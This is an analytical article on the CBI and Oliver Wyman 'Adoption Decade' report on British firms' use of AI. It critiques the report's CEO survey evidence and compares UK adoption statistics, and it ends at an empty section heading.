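# The CBI and Oliver Wyman report calling for a British "Adoption Decade" for AI

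## The report, its authors and its political setting

On 18 August 2026 the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which lobbies government on behalf of employers, and the management consultancy Oliver Wyman published a report on how British firms use artificial intelligence (AI). *The adoption decade: Closing the execution divide and making AI work for Britain* runs to about 100 pages. The two organisations call on government, business, workers and civil society to move AI from trials into everyday work over the next ten years, in every region and in firms of every size.

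The CBI and Oliver Wyman argue that steam power, electricity and the internet brought their largest gains once they had spread through firms, a process economists call diffusion. They expect the same of AI, because invention alone does not raise living standards. Britain, they say, already has the research, the talent and the strategy, but too few of its firms have moved beyond pilots, which are limited trials of AI tools that have not become part of normal operations. They call the gap between firms that run AI at scale in redesigned work and firms still experimenting with it the "execution divide". Redesign here means changing the steps, roles and decisions in a piece of work, rather than adding an AI tool to the old steps. As evidence, they cite a survey of chief executives in which 49% of "deployment leaders", but only 15% of "laggards", reported that AI had met or beaten their expectations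 for return on investment (what a firm gains from its spending, relative to the cost). The barriers they list are practical and include an unclear business case, a shortage of skills and uncertainty about regulation. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), usually firms with fewer than 250 employees, have the least money and time to overcome them.

By August much of this was already government policy. In March the then Chancellor had used the Mais Lecture, an annual speech on economic policy, to set the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, describes the government's summit of 8 June as a deliberate shift from ambition to adoption. Ministers released a set of industry plans the same day, and the manufacturing plan in the UK government's *AI Champions'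 Adoption Plans* (2026) already described the problem as no longer invention but deployment. Other business groups also took up the theme. The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), a collection of essays from November, has a foreword by the minister for AI. One contributor, Nisreen Ameen of the University of Reading, gave her chapter the dissenting title "Britain’s AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". The CBI and Oliver Wyman added a programme to the familiar diagnosis and asked to help run it.

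### Who wrote it, and with whose help

The CBI says its 850 members comprise 1,200 registered companies and more than 150,000 members of trade associations, so most of the firms it speaks for belong to it only through trade associations. Marsh, a group with more than 95,000 staff and annual revenue of $27 billion, owns Oliver Wyman and also sells insurance and risk services. Lisa Quest, who signed the foreword with the CBI's chief executive, Rain Newton-Smith, heads both Marsh's British business and Oliver Wyman in the UK and Ireland. One of the report's many requests is for ministers to help make Britain a global hub for financing and insuring AI infrastructure, a field in which Marsh works.

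A taskforce of 13 organisations did much to shape the report: Zurich, Kier, BT, AstraZeneca, Smith+Nephew, Capita, Evri, Sage, Lloyds Banking Group, Accenture, Asda, Pearson and CPI. The project team held interviews and roundtables with them, and also heard from two CBI committees, government representatives and a research panel of AI experts from civil society. The report does not name these experts or give the number of interviews.

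Several of these contributors sell what the report recommends buying. Accenture advises companies on AI and builds systems for them, Capita runs outsourced services, Sage sells business software with AI in it, and Pearson sells courses and qualifications. Oliver Wyman advises firms on the kind of reorganisation the report prescribes. Such companies are worth consulting because they have seen many AI projects succeed and fail. But the report identifies the people it quotes only by labels such as "taskforce member", so when someone urges executives to get certified in AI, or calls data "the absolute fundamentals", readers cannot tell whether the speaker is a buyer or a seller.

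The chapter on economic growth leaves out research by bodies with a "natural bias", on the ground that their estimates lean towards their business models. The rest of the report does not apply that rule. The chapter on business demand relies on Oliver Wyman's own survey for the execution divide. It also cites a finding from IBM, which sells AI, that 61% of chief executives are preparing to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with limited human direction) at scale. The CBI's *AI skills report*, from earlier in 2026, supports several points about training and leadership. A note on the last page says that the authors have not verified information that others gave them. None of this makes the findings wrong, but it does make the report a statement of what a group of large companies believes, with public statistics alongside, so its claims are best weighed one at a time.

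The list of taskforce members includes no trade union, which is awkward because the CBI and Oliver Wyman want workers as partners. A month earlier, the TUC (2026), the federation to which most British unions belong, had called the routine exclusion of workers from decisions about technology a key barrier to adoption. The CBI and Oliver Wyman partly agree. They advise firms to involve employees in redesigning the work they do, and they want workers included in later talks on a code of practice.

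### A slow economy and a new government

Britain's economy has grown slowly since the financial crisis. Oliver Wyman's *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity* cites World Bank and International Labour Organization data showing that between 2008 and 2025 the economy grew by an average of 1.2% a year and output per worker by 0.4%. The CBI compares these figures with about 2% and 1.3% for the United States, and 1.1% and 0.7% for the European Union. Compounded over seventeen years, 0.4% a year adds about 7% to output per worker, while 1.3% adds about 25%. The British figures also imply that about two-thirds of growth came from more people working and only a third from each of them producing more. A technology that might raise output per worker is therefore appealing, though estimates of how much AI could add vary widely.

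The government's main answer had been the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the plan seeks to expand computing infrastructure, build computing capacity under national control and promote AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. Much of the work fell to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023.

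Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, four weeks before the CBI's launch, and abolished DSIT at once. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from that week, sets out where its work went:

- The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, took AI strategy, the public sector's own adoption of AI, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce sits alongside.
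- The business department took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which works on modernising public services.

Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, a former civil servant who had entered Parliament only in 2024. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Narayan had been minister for AI and online safety, a junior post, since September 2025. He is the first AI minister with a seat at Cabinet, though the press often calls him simply Britain's first AI minister. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists his job as joint between the Cabinet Office and BIST.

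The reorganisation divided opinion. Supporters argued that science policy does more good inside a powerful economic department than in a small one of its own. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, told ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that an AI minister with Cabinet authority would have real influence across Whitehall, but he wanted the Action Plan protected from delay. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, calls abolishing DSIT "a big mistake" that will waste time. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, objects in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the new minister's responsibilities straddle two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service and its incubator for AI tools.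 She adds that the Service had already struggled to drive digital change from the Cabinet Office, so moving AI to the centre of government does not guarantee progress.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman are less critical of the redistribution. They call it an opportunity to tie AI policy more closely to business growth and public services, but warn that coordination and accountability are now essential. They were asking the new minister to sponsor their main proposal, so they had little reason to open with a complaint about his job. Still, their requests would need a lot of coordination. They ask BIST for public computing capacity, DCMS for better access to government data, and the Cabinet Office, with help from both, for a simpler route through the regulators.

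### What the report contains

The report groups its eleven recommendations under four "target outcomes". The AI stack is the layers needed to supply AI: energy, data centres, chips, computing capacity, data, models, applications, and the services that install and check them. AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, or the way a firm manages them, so that others can rely on them.

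| Target outcome | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity and living standards | Make AI adoption a national productivity mission | Government, industry and civil society |
| Adoption at scale and a competitive British AI stack | Build the organisational foundations for AI | Business |
| | Learn from local intermediaries and other firms | Business |
| | Strengthen research and development, including public computing and data | Government |
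| | Speed up investment in infrastructure across the regions | Government |
| | Speed up government's own adoption, and use its purchasing to spread AI | Government |
| Trusted and responsible adoption | Put sound governance in place | Business |
| | Convene talks on shared principles and explore a voluntary code | CBI |
| | Adapt regulation, through assurance and clearer routes to regulators | Government |
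| A workforce and society ready for AI | Build AI knowledge into education, job support and retraining | Government |
| | Keep investing in skills at every level | Business |

Most of the eleven recommendations combine several proposals. Those on regulation and on education and retraining contain six each. The last chapter lists three immediate actions. The first is to set up a Business AI Adoption Delivery Group, a temporary partnership of government and industry that the CBI would convene. The second is for firms to take "no-regret" steps, chiefly choosing a few valuable uses of AI and moving them from pilot to full operation. The third is for government to clear practical obstacles, including grid connections and the lack of consistent statistics on adoption.

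For the launch the CBI cut all this down to four headline requests. The CBI's *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* (2026), the press release, asks for:

- the delivery group;
- a voluntary Responsible AI Adoption Code, with a public pledge for firms to sign;
- a national push on AI skills, including a National AI Literacy Standard;
- a "no wrong door" system, in which whichever regulator a firm contacts first can direct it to the right rules and the right officials.

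The four headline requests come from different levels of the report, which can confuse anyone who compares the two documents. The delivery group is an immediate action, not one of the eleven recommendations, while the literacy standard and "no wrong door" are single items within larger bundles. The report's diagnosis is mostly about how firms manage themselves, but the headline requests are mostly for things that government or some collective body would have to provide. The four omit computing, energy and planning, though computing and energy appear in a longer list of seven on the CBI's website, which presents the report as the start of a "sustained campaign".

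### First reactions

Narayan called the report "a welcome contribution to the discussion". The minister restated the aim of making Britain the leading adopter of AI in the G7 and pointed to existing commitments to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and to spend more than £200 million on helping workers and businesses adopt the technology. He did not commit the government to any of the four requests. His words also appeared in the CBI's press release, so they are more a courtesy arranged in advance than a considered reply.

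News coverage on the day followed the press release closely. LBC's *Make AI adoption Britain’s national economic priority, says CBI* added figures from a separate survey of 1,200 businesses by Lloyds Banking Group, a member of the taskforce. In that survey, 58% of firms said they believed AI had created jobs in their organisation, and 31% said their workforce lacked the skills it needed.

Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a calmer view. Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics and became an AI ambassador for the UK in December 2025, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist* (2026). He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that AI would bring an "intense" industrial transformation but that Britain "has some time" to adapt "if we act now to prepare", LBC reported. He said AI companies were exaggerating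 the speed of change to impress investors. His quoted remarks were about AI in general, not the CBI's proposals. Johnson also chairs the AI Economics Institute, a government research body that the CBI and Oliver Wyman want to lead efforts to measure whether firms are benefiting from adopting AI.

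## The survey behind the "execution divide"

The case for an execution divide rests mainly on the survey of chief executives, in which 49% of deployment leaders were satisfied with their return on investment, compared with 15% of laggards. The CBI and Oliver Wyman conclude that firms now differ less in their technology than in how well they use it.

*The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) published the original figures in April. It reports the third annual survey by the Oliver Wyman Forum, the consultancy's think tank, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The survey covers mergers, boards and geopolitics as well as AI.

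### Who answered, and what counts as a leader

The survey covered 415 chief executives between 12 January and 13 March 2026, 266 from public companies and 149 from private ones. Oliver Wyman's August summary wrongly describes all 415 as heads of NYSE-listed companies. There were 231 respondents from North America, 132 from Europe, 36 from the Asia-Pacific region and 16 from the rest of the world. Annual revenue was below $1 billion at 187 companies, between $1 billion and $5 billion at 128, between $5 billion and $10 billion at 41, and above $10 billion at 59.

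A deployment leader is a company that runs AI tools or agents at scale in at least two areas of its business, such as customer service or forecasting. The chief executives classified their own companies by answering the question "What stage has your company reached in deploying AI?"

Kreacic and colleagues do not define "laggard", but their figures suggest that it means any company that is not a leader. They report that redesigning roles and workflows was a priority for 49% of leaders, 32% of companies "stuck in pilots" and 38% of the whole sample. Those figures are consistent if leaders make up about 35% of the sample and the second group is all the rest. The ROI figures and the regional shares of leaders imply much the same proportion. On that reading, laggards include both companies that run AI at scale only in customer service and companies with no plans for AI.

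The 49% would then be based on about 145 chief executives and the 15% on about 270. With groups of that size, a gap of 34 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The published figures vary slightly, but not enough to change the overall finding much. Oliver Wyman's *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), the survey's press release, puts the laggards at 17%, and the survey report gives satisfaction across the whole sample as 27% in one place and 28% in another.

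The meaning of "ROI" matters more. It is the chief executive's opinion, measured against their own expectations, so one who promised the board little is easier to satisfy. Of the whole sample, 53% said it was too early to judge. If each respondent could give only one answer, at least six in ten of the laggards who did not report success must have said "too early". The 15% therefore does not mean that AI has disappointed the other 85%. Part of the gap is between companies that have run AI long enough to judge it and those that have not.

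### What it can say about British firms

Kreacic and colleagues publish no separate results for Britain and do not say how many of the 132 European companies are British. Among the three main regions, Europe had the smallest share of deployment leaders, at 30%, compared with 37% in North America and 47% in Asia-Pacific.

Company size is a bigger obstacle than geography to applying the survey to British businesses. A company with sales of $900 million counts as small in this survey, whereas the CBI worries most about SMEs. About 45% of large companies, those with revenue above $5 billion, had scaled AI in operational efficiency and in customer service, compared with about 20% of small ones. The two groups were close only in employee productivity, where a small company can buy a cheap tool off the shelf. The survey is reasonable evidence about the kind of multinational that sat on the CBI's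 taskforce, but it provides little evidence about a 40-person engineering firm in the Midlands, for which official surveys of British businesses are a better guide.

The CBI and Oliver Wyman nonetheless use the same 415 answers for their main table on how far companies have got in adopting AI. They cite the survey in a note, but the table appears in a chapter about adoption in Britain, so a hurried reader could think it describes British businesses.

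| Business area | Scaled or agentic AI | Exploring or piloting | No AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational efficiency | 27% | 70% | 4% |
| Customer service and sales | 27% | 63% | 10% |
| Employee productivity | 26% | 67% | 7% |
| Analytics and forecasting | 24% | 70% | 6% |
| New products and revenue | 15% | 63% | 22% |
| Risk, controls and compliance | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| Strategic plans and decisions | 12% | 65% | 23% |

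Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. Almost every company is at least trying AI in the first four areas, and about a quarter have scaled it in each. Progress is slower where mistakes are more serious or regulators oversee the work.

Kreacic and colleagues found that, averaged across the areas, 18% of companies had deployed AI-assisted tools at scale and fewer than 3% had deployed autonomous agents at scale, so the label "scaled or agentic" makes the first column sound more advanced than it is. The companies answered in the first months of 2026, and the figure for agents is probably the most out of date.

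### Satisfaction fell from the year before

The CBI and Oliver Wyman leave out a less encouraging result from the same survey. The share of chief executives who said ROI had met or exceeded expectations fell from 38% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, while the share who said it was too early to tell rose from 41% to 53%.

The two samples differ, which weakens the comparison. The Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2025* (2025) covered only 165 chief executives, all from NYSE-listed companies. Kreacic and colleagues say the trends held when they checked the yearly changes against a matched sample of NYSE companies. They interpret the fall as a sign of realism, because redesigning work at scale is slower and harder than early enthusiasm suggested. That may be right, but expectations could also have risen faster than results.

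The share of companies reporting an effect above 10% on costs or revenue also fell, from 17% to 12%. Even this measure can overstate AI's effect on costs, because the question was about AI's impact as a percentage of the company's "total cost savings". Taken literally, that wording would include a company that cut its costs by 2% and credited AI with a fifth of the cut, though AI had lowered its costs by only 0.4%.

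Other surveys have found worse results. *PwC's global chairman says most leaders have forgotten 'the basics'* (Brady and Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in January that 56% of companies in new research by the accountancy firm PwC were getting "nothing" out of AI. In the Oliver Wyman survey, nearly a quarter of chief executives reported no effect on revenue. Different questions probably explain some of the gap, since a chief executive who can answer "too early to assess" has less reason to answer "nothing".

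The definition of "leader" also changed between the two years. In 2025 it meant a company that credited AI with an effect of more than 10% on revenue or costs, and only 28 of the 165 qualified. The Oliver Wyman Forum's *How AI Leaders Are Taking Flight*, a follow-up study, found that 79% of those leaders were satisfied with their ROI, against 28% of the others. That result is close to circular, because the leaders were selected for reporting good results. The 2026 definition is better because it sorts companies by what they have deployed, but it still doesn't establish whether deployment produced the returns.

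### Does scaling AI cause the returns?

Kreacic and colleagues call "Deployment drives ROI" the survey's clearest finding on AI. But the survey collected data from each company only once, and the same gap would appear if companies had scaled up AI because their pilots had already paid off.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI pays off in 280 of 1,000 firms because of the kind of work they do, and that scaling it up makes no difference to whether it pays off. Firms whose pilots go well are keener to expand, so 67% of the 280 (188 firms) scale up. Of the 720 firms where AI does not pay off, 27% (194 firms) scale up anyway, perhaps because a competitor has or because the board insists.

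| Invented firms | AI pays | AI does not pay | Total | Share where AI pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled up ("leaders") | 188 | 194 | 382 | 49% |
| Did not scale up ("laggards") | 92 | 526 | 618 | 15% |
| All firms | 280 | 720 | 1,000 | 28% |

The example reproduces the survey's figures exactly, even though scaling caused none of the success in it. If ministers persuaded all 618 laggards to scale up, the success rate among leaders would fall from 49% to 28%, and 526 more firms would have spent money on scaling that did not work for them.

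Real companies have good reason to behave like this. The CBI and Oliver Wyman advise firms to set "scale-or-stop" criteria for each pilot, expanding the good ones and closing the rest. Firms that followed this advice would produce a gap between leaders and laggards even if scaling did not increase returns.

Other differences between the two groups could also contribute to the ROI gap. Large companies are more likely to have scaled AI, and the very largest are nearly five times as likely as midsize companies to report AI-driven cost savings above 10%. Technology, media and telecoms companies report such savings at almost twice the average rate. The CBI and Oliver Wyman describe the ROI gap as one "within industries", but the 49% and 15% figures cover all industries together. Kreacic and colleagues say they allowed for size when comparing companies owned by private equity with others, but they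 mention no such adjustment for the ROI gap.

Good management may matter too, since a well-run company is likely both to finish its AI projects and to profit from them. The CBI and Oliver Wyman mention the link between good management and finishing projects in their chapter on measurement, but do not apply it to their headline figure. The same person also answered both questions, and the reputation of a chief executive who has introduced AI across the company depends partly on its success.

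Scaling may still account for some of the 34 points. An AI system has fixed costs, such as data cleaning, security checks and staff training, and a company that spreads them over ten departments should earn more on each pound spent than one that stops at a single team. The survey cannot measure how much of the gap this explains.

An experiment could test whether scaling up AI raises returns or whether firms merely expand what already works. Researchers would recruit firms whose pilots had gone about equally well, choose half at random, and give those firms money and expert help to scale up. After two years they would compare the two groups' accounts and output per worker, rather than opinions. If scaling raises returns, the firms that got help should earn more on each pound spent; otherwise, returns should be about the same. A third group, also given help to redesign its work, would test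 whether changing workflows raises returns further.

This could be done in practice. A public support scheme with more applicants than places could allocate places by lottery, and a large retailer could introduce a new system in its branches in random order. More cheaply, the Oliver Wyman Forum could follow the same companies from year to year and record how each pilot performed before the company decided whether to expand it. That would show whether the results or the expansion came first, though it would not account for every difference between good and bad managers.

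### Three stages and seven components

The CBI and Oliver Wyman explain the divide with a picture of how companies mature. It comes from Oliver Wyman's own consulting work and has three stages:

- In the "AI wild west", enthusiasm is high, many teams have ideas and a few produce quick successes. Most firms are here today.
- In "AI coordinated", the company picks fewer and bigger projects, sets common standards, and directs money and skilled people from the centre. The diagram calls these firms "value generators".
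- In "AI everywhere", AI is part of ordinary work and the business teams run it themselves, within agreed limits. These firms are "transformers".

Central control rises in the second stage and loosens in the third, once the rules are familiar. This is a useful warning to a company that responds to chaos by setting up a permanent AI department to approve everything. But the picture includes no test of which stage a company has reached, and it gives no numbers apart from "most firms today". Its stages also don't match the survey's categories. A company that runs AI at scale in two departments that never speak to each other could be a deployment leader in the survey and still be in the "wild west" stage.

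To move a firm along, the CBI and Oliver Wyman list seven components of good practice:

- Senior leaders sponsor AI openly and tie it to the company's main goals, instead of leaving it to the IT department.
- Teams redesign workflows, starting from a business problem such as slow service or high costs.
- The company sets up governance, with rules on data, security and human oversight that are stricter where the risk is greater.
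- The centre looks after security, approved tools and suppliers, while business units decide where AI is useful and change their own processes.
- The company invests in what AI depends on, including clean data, systems that connect to each other, and skills.
- Staff are free to experiment, but managers turn the results into a short list of projects and close the weak ones.
- The company measures value by results such as error rates or costs, because the number of people using a tool shows only that they use it.

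Most of this advice would suit any large computer project. A member of one of the CBI's committees partly acknowledges this in the report, remarking that many institutions struggled to scale such changes even without AI. The advice may still be good, but the evidence for it is thin. The list summarises what leading firms do, drawing partly on the taskforce, and for most of the seven practices the report does not show how often laggards do the same. If laggards have executive sponsors and approved-tool lists just as often, those practices cannot explain the divide.

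The CEO survey allows a rough comparison on two of them, board involvement and redesign. Boards had become more involved in AI strategy at 42% of the companies with high returns, against 23% on average, though boards may also take more interest in AI once it starts making money. On redesign, Kreacic and colleagues found the gap of 49% to 32%.

That second result gives the CBI only modest support. The figures concern chief executives' priorities for the next year or two, not work they have already redesigned. Among the deployment leaders, 49% made redesign a priority, the same share as among large companies in general. The survey also does not report whether companies that redesigned their work earned more than equally advanced companies that did not. The Oliver Wyman Forum wrote after its 2025 survey that some of the AI leaders' success came from individual and tactical productivity gains,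 and that true transformation was still to come.

Chief executives surveyed by BCG, another large consultancy, do seem to believe in redesign. In *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution*, 55% of the 152 respondents said AI's financial impact was limited because people, workflows and incentives had not been redesigned for it. Almost as many, 49%, blamed gaps in technology or data, so it is too early to say that the technology divide has closed.

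### One process, redesigned

The CBI and Oliver Wyman use customer service to illustrate the argument for redesign, and they list the tasks involved. The details below are invented.

An online retailer gets 400 complaints a day about late parcels. For each one, a clerk spends ten minutes looking up the order in one system and the parcel in the courier's, then five minutes writing a reply. Any refund waits a day for a supervisor's approval. The retailer buys an AI tool that drafts the replies, which cuts the writing to one minute. The clerk's time per complaint falls from 15 minutes to 11, but customers still wait a day for a refund to be approved.

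Redesigning the process would go roughly like this:

1. The head of customer service takes charge of the project and records the starting point: the cost of each complaint, the time to settle it, and how many customers have to write again.
2. Clerks and managers map the whole process and mark each decision. They find that supervisors approve nearly every refund under £30.
3. They divide up the work. The AI system reads the message, checks both databases and proposes a remedy. It issues refunds under £30 by itself, and passes larger sums and unusual cases to a clerk.
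4. Jobs change to match. Clerks spend their day on difficult cases, and supervisors check a sample of the automatic refunds instead of approving each one.
5. The retailer connects its system to the courier's, rewrites its instructions to staff, trains them, and makes sure that a customer can always reach a person.
6. It tries the new process on a tenth of complaints for two months, compares the results with the starting point, and then expands it or stops.

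Most of the gain comes from the third and fourth steps, which remove the searching and the day's wait. A drafting tool could not have removed either. The work is also harder than buying software, because finance has to agree to the £30 limit, the courier has to share its data, and someone has to take responsibility for wrong refunds. A shop with five complaints a day would face many of the same costs and might never earn them back, so the advice suits large firms better than small ones.

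### Requests to government that leave redesign alone

If the value lies in redesign, the four headline requests in the CBI's press release are an odd choice. None of them, including the delivery group and the simpler route through the regulators, would change how a company handles complaints. In BCG's survey, only 22% of chief executives named external factors, a category that includes regulation, scarce talent and the market, among the limits on AI's financial impact.

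Redesigning work is arguably the firms' own job, and the CBI and Oliver Wyman give it to them. It is part of their first recommendation to business, and their "no-regret" steps begin with boards testing themselves against the seven components. Ministers can't reorganise how a retailer handles refunds, but government can make it easier for a firm that wants to change its work to find trained people and get a clear answer from a regulator. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans*, from June, also says the real gains will come from redesigning how businesses work.

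This is a fair answer for large companies, which can pay for the work, keep the profits, and hire Oliver Wyman or one of its competitors to help. It works less well for smaller firms, which the CBI and Oliver Wyman acknowledge cannot afford to learn by trial and error. In their chapter on business demand, they observe that these firms often need help choosing a use for AI, selecting a supplier and changing their processes more than they need another general explanation of the technology. They want local bodies such as universities, colleges and combined authorities to provide that help, and larger companies to mentor their suppliers. They also propose a shared library of worked examples that includes costs and failed pilots.

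Those proposals come closest to addressing the problem the survey is supposed to reveal. An honest account of a failed pilot could save dozens of other firms from the same mistake, but the firm that paid for the pilot gains little by publishing one. That gives government or a trade body a good reason to step in, and the proposals deserve more prominence than some of the four headline requests.

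## What UK data show about firms' use of AI

The chief executives' survey is a poor guide to a typical British firm, but the CBI and Oliver Wyman also cite an official survey, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), by DSIT, the former science department. The CBI notes that 35% of British firms using AI had delivered new or improved products or services, while only 12% had "realised measurable increases in revenue". It takes this as further evidence that the benefits of AI are going mainly to a few companies that execute well.

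### DSIT's survey of 3,500 firms

DSIT published the research in January 2026, but the interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the figures were more than a year old when the CBI used them. Interviewers telephoned private firms with at least five employees, asked for the person responsible for technology, and completed 3,500 interviews. They also spoke to 100 of the firms at greater length. They avoided mentioning AI when they introduced the survey, because in early tests some firms that did not use it had thought the subject irrelevant to them. Mentioning it would probably have led more non-users to hang up, which would have made the share of users look too high. Only 9% of the firms called gave an interview, so some bias may remain even though DSIT weighted the answers by firm size and industry.

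Sixteen percent of firms were using AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% did neither. Of all firms, 51% considered AI irrelevant to their organisation. Use increased with firm size, from 14% of firms with five to nine employees to 36% of those with 250 or more. The sector with the highest use was information and communication, at 43%. In construction, 88% of firms neither used AI nor planned to.

DSIT counted firms piloting AI as users, but few users were only piloting it. Text tools such as ChatGPT were by far the most common kind of AI. Of the firms that had them, 15% were still piloting them and 60% had put them into live use within the past year. Most of the tools were so new that it would be surprising if many firms had already seen their revenue rise.

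The 12% of AI users that reported higher revenue may not owe the increase to AI. DSIT asked firms whether their revenue had changed since they adopted AI, and many of those interviewed at length had no formal way of tracing revenue to AI. The CBI, not DSIT, called the increase "measurable". Only 16% of the firms with higher revenue credited AI "to a great extent", or about 2% of all AI users.

Revenue also measures only part of what firms can gain from AI. 65% of firms said they were interested in AI for efficiency or productivity, and only 6% for new or better products. A firm that saves staff time may earn more profit without selling anything extra, and 34% of firms using AI said it had cut their costs. When DSIT offered a list of possible effects, 75% of users chose better workforce productivity, but when it asked them to put a percentage on the change, 56% reported a rise and 35% reported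 none. The figures the CBI quotes suggest that AI has led to new products more often than to extra sales, but they don't show that the firms without extra revenue executed badly.

### Why the totals differ

Four weeks before the CBI's launch, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published newer figures in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). They come from its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which 38,637 firms answered in June 2026. Among firms with ten or more employees, 35% used at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in September 2023. The share was 28% for firms with fewer than ten employees and 49% for those with 250 or more.

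The government has since repeated DSIT's survey, publishing the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) on 29 October. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had doubled to 32%, and that 52% of larger firms used it. DSIT's original figure of one in six is therefore out of date.

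Private surveys give a much wider range. The Lloyds survey of 1,200 firms, which LBC reported alongside the CBI's launch, found 61% using AI. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) covers a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, and CLH News' *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* covers one by the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB). Enterprise Nation, a small-business network, published its own research in *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* reports figures from Capital on Tap, a credit card provider for small firms, and ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption* reports a survey by Intuit, a software company that also serves them.

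| Who collected the figures | Date | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital on Tap | 2026 | Small and medium-sized | Paying for an AI tool | 12.8% |
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | Five or more employees | Any AI technology, including pilots | 16% |
| Enterprise Nation | 2026 | 1,320 micro and small | Regular use | 21% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Ten or more employees | At least one technology from a list | 35% |
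| British Chambers of Commerce | Published March 2026 | 94% SMEs | "Actively using" AI | 54% |
| FSB | 2026 | Small | Using AI | 55% |
| Lloyds | Reported August 2026 | 1,200 businesses | Using AI | 61% |
| Intuit | 2026 | Small | Regular use | 88% |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different dates. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) put AI use across firms of all sizes at 25% in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points from September 2023, so any overall figure from early 2025 will be too low for today.

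The mix of firms surveyed also affects the measured adoption rate, because large firms use AI more but are rare. DSIT interviewed 318 firms with at least 250 employees, then weighted them to count as 62 of the 3,500, in line with their share of British businesses. It also interviewed extra firms in industries likely to use AI, and its weighting roughly halved the influence of two of those industries: information and communication, and finance and real estate. Before weighting, 700 of the 3,500 firms, or 20%, used AI. A survey without this weighting can overstate adoption even if every firm answers accurately.

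Estimates also depend on how surveys define AI use. Capital on Tap counts only firms that pay for AI, which leaves out those using only free chatbots. Enterprise Nation found that 34% of one-person businesses and 68% of larger ones used AI, but only 21% of its whole sample used it regularly. According to SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*, 6% had built it into daily work across the business.

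The reported share of firms using AI can also depend on who answers the survey. The ONS cites figures from senior executives in which 71% of British firms used AI. Executives take a broad view of the company, while a technology manager may not know what colleagues do on their own initiative, as DSIT acknowledges. Workers report more use than firms do, with 55% of employed people telling the ONS that they used AI for work or education. Surveys by business groups and software companies probably also attract firms already interested in technology, which may help explain Intuit's 88%.

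The official figures from 2026 are the safest guide to how many British firms use AI, and they agree on about a third. Lloyds' 61% is close to the totals from the two business groups. A minister could make a target look easily met or badly missed by setting it with one kind of survey and measuring progress with the other.

### Wide use and modest returns

Most of this use is light. In June 2026 the ONS asked for the first time how extensively firms use AI, and only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees said they used it extensively. At 15% of all firms that size, over half the staff used AI in their daily work. The average AI-using firm had 1.6 kinds of AI technology, up only slightly from 1.4 in late 2023. ABC Money reports that in the government's October survey, only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations. Half of the adopters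 reported higher productivity, though the gains were generally modest.

Researchers at the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, found the same pattern in evidence from around the world. Their October 2026 paper, *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere. But only 46% have got beyond pilots, one in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, and 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from it.

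The researchers argue that gains shrink at each step from a task to a job, a team, an organisation and the economy. In software, the clearest example, AI has more than tripled the amount of code that developers write with it, but the software they release has grown by only 30% because people still have to check and test each release. This example supports redesigning work better than the CEO survey does, because it shows where the time goes. However, the international percentages are a weaker guide to Britain, and the technology company Bytes, which commissioned the study, has an interest in firms investing more.

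Some surveys have more positive results. City AM's *UK firms eye AI spending in 2026, but skills gap threatens rollout* cites earlier Lloyds research in which 82% of AI users reported productivity gains and 76% reported better profitability. According to CLH News, 59% of small firms in the FSB's survey reported productivity gains and 24% reported higher revenue, twice the share DSIT found. All these answers are the firms' own judgements, and few firms can know what their profits would have been without AI.

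Large savings in labour should eventually affect staffing, so job numbers are a partial check on whether firms are making them. So far the effect is small. The ONS cites January 2026 results from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of company executives, which found that AI had made no material difference to most firms' employee numbers over the previous three years. In the ONS's own June survey, 6% of firms using AI to improve their operations had reduced headcount because of it, 1% had increased headcount and 63% reported no change. Firms may be using the time saved to do more or better work, but if so, this has added little to their revenue so far.

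### Do better-managed firms adopt AI?

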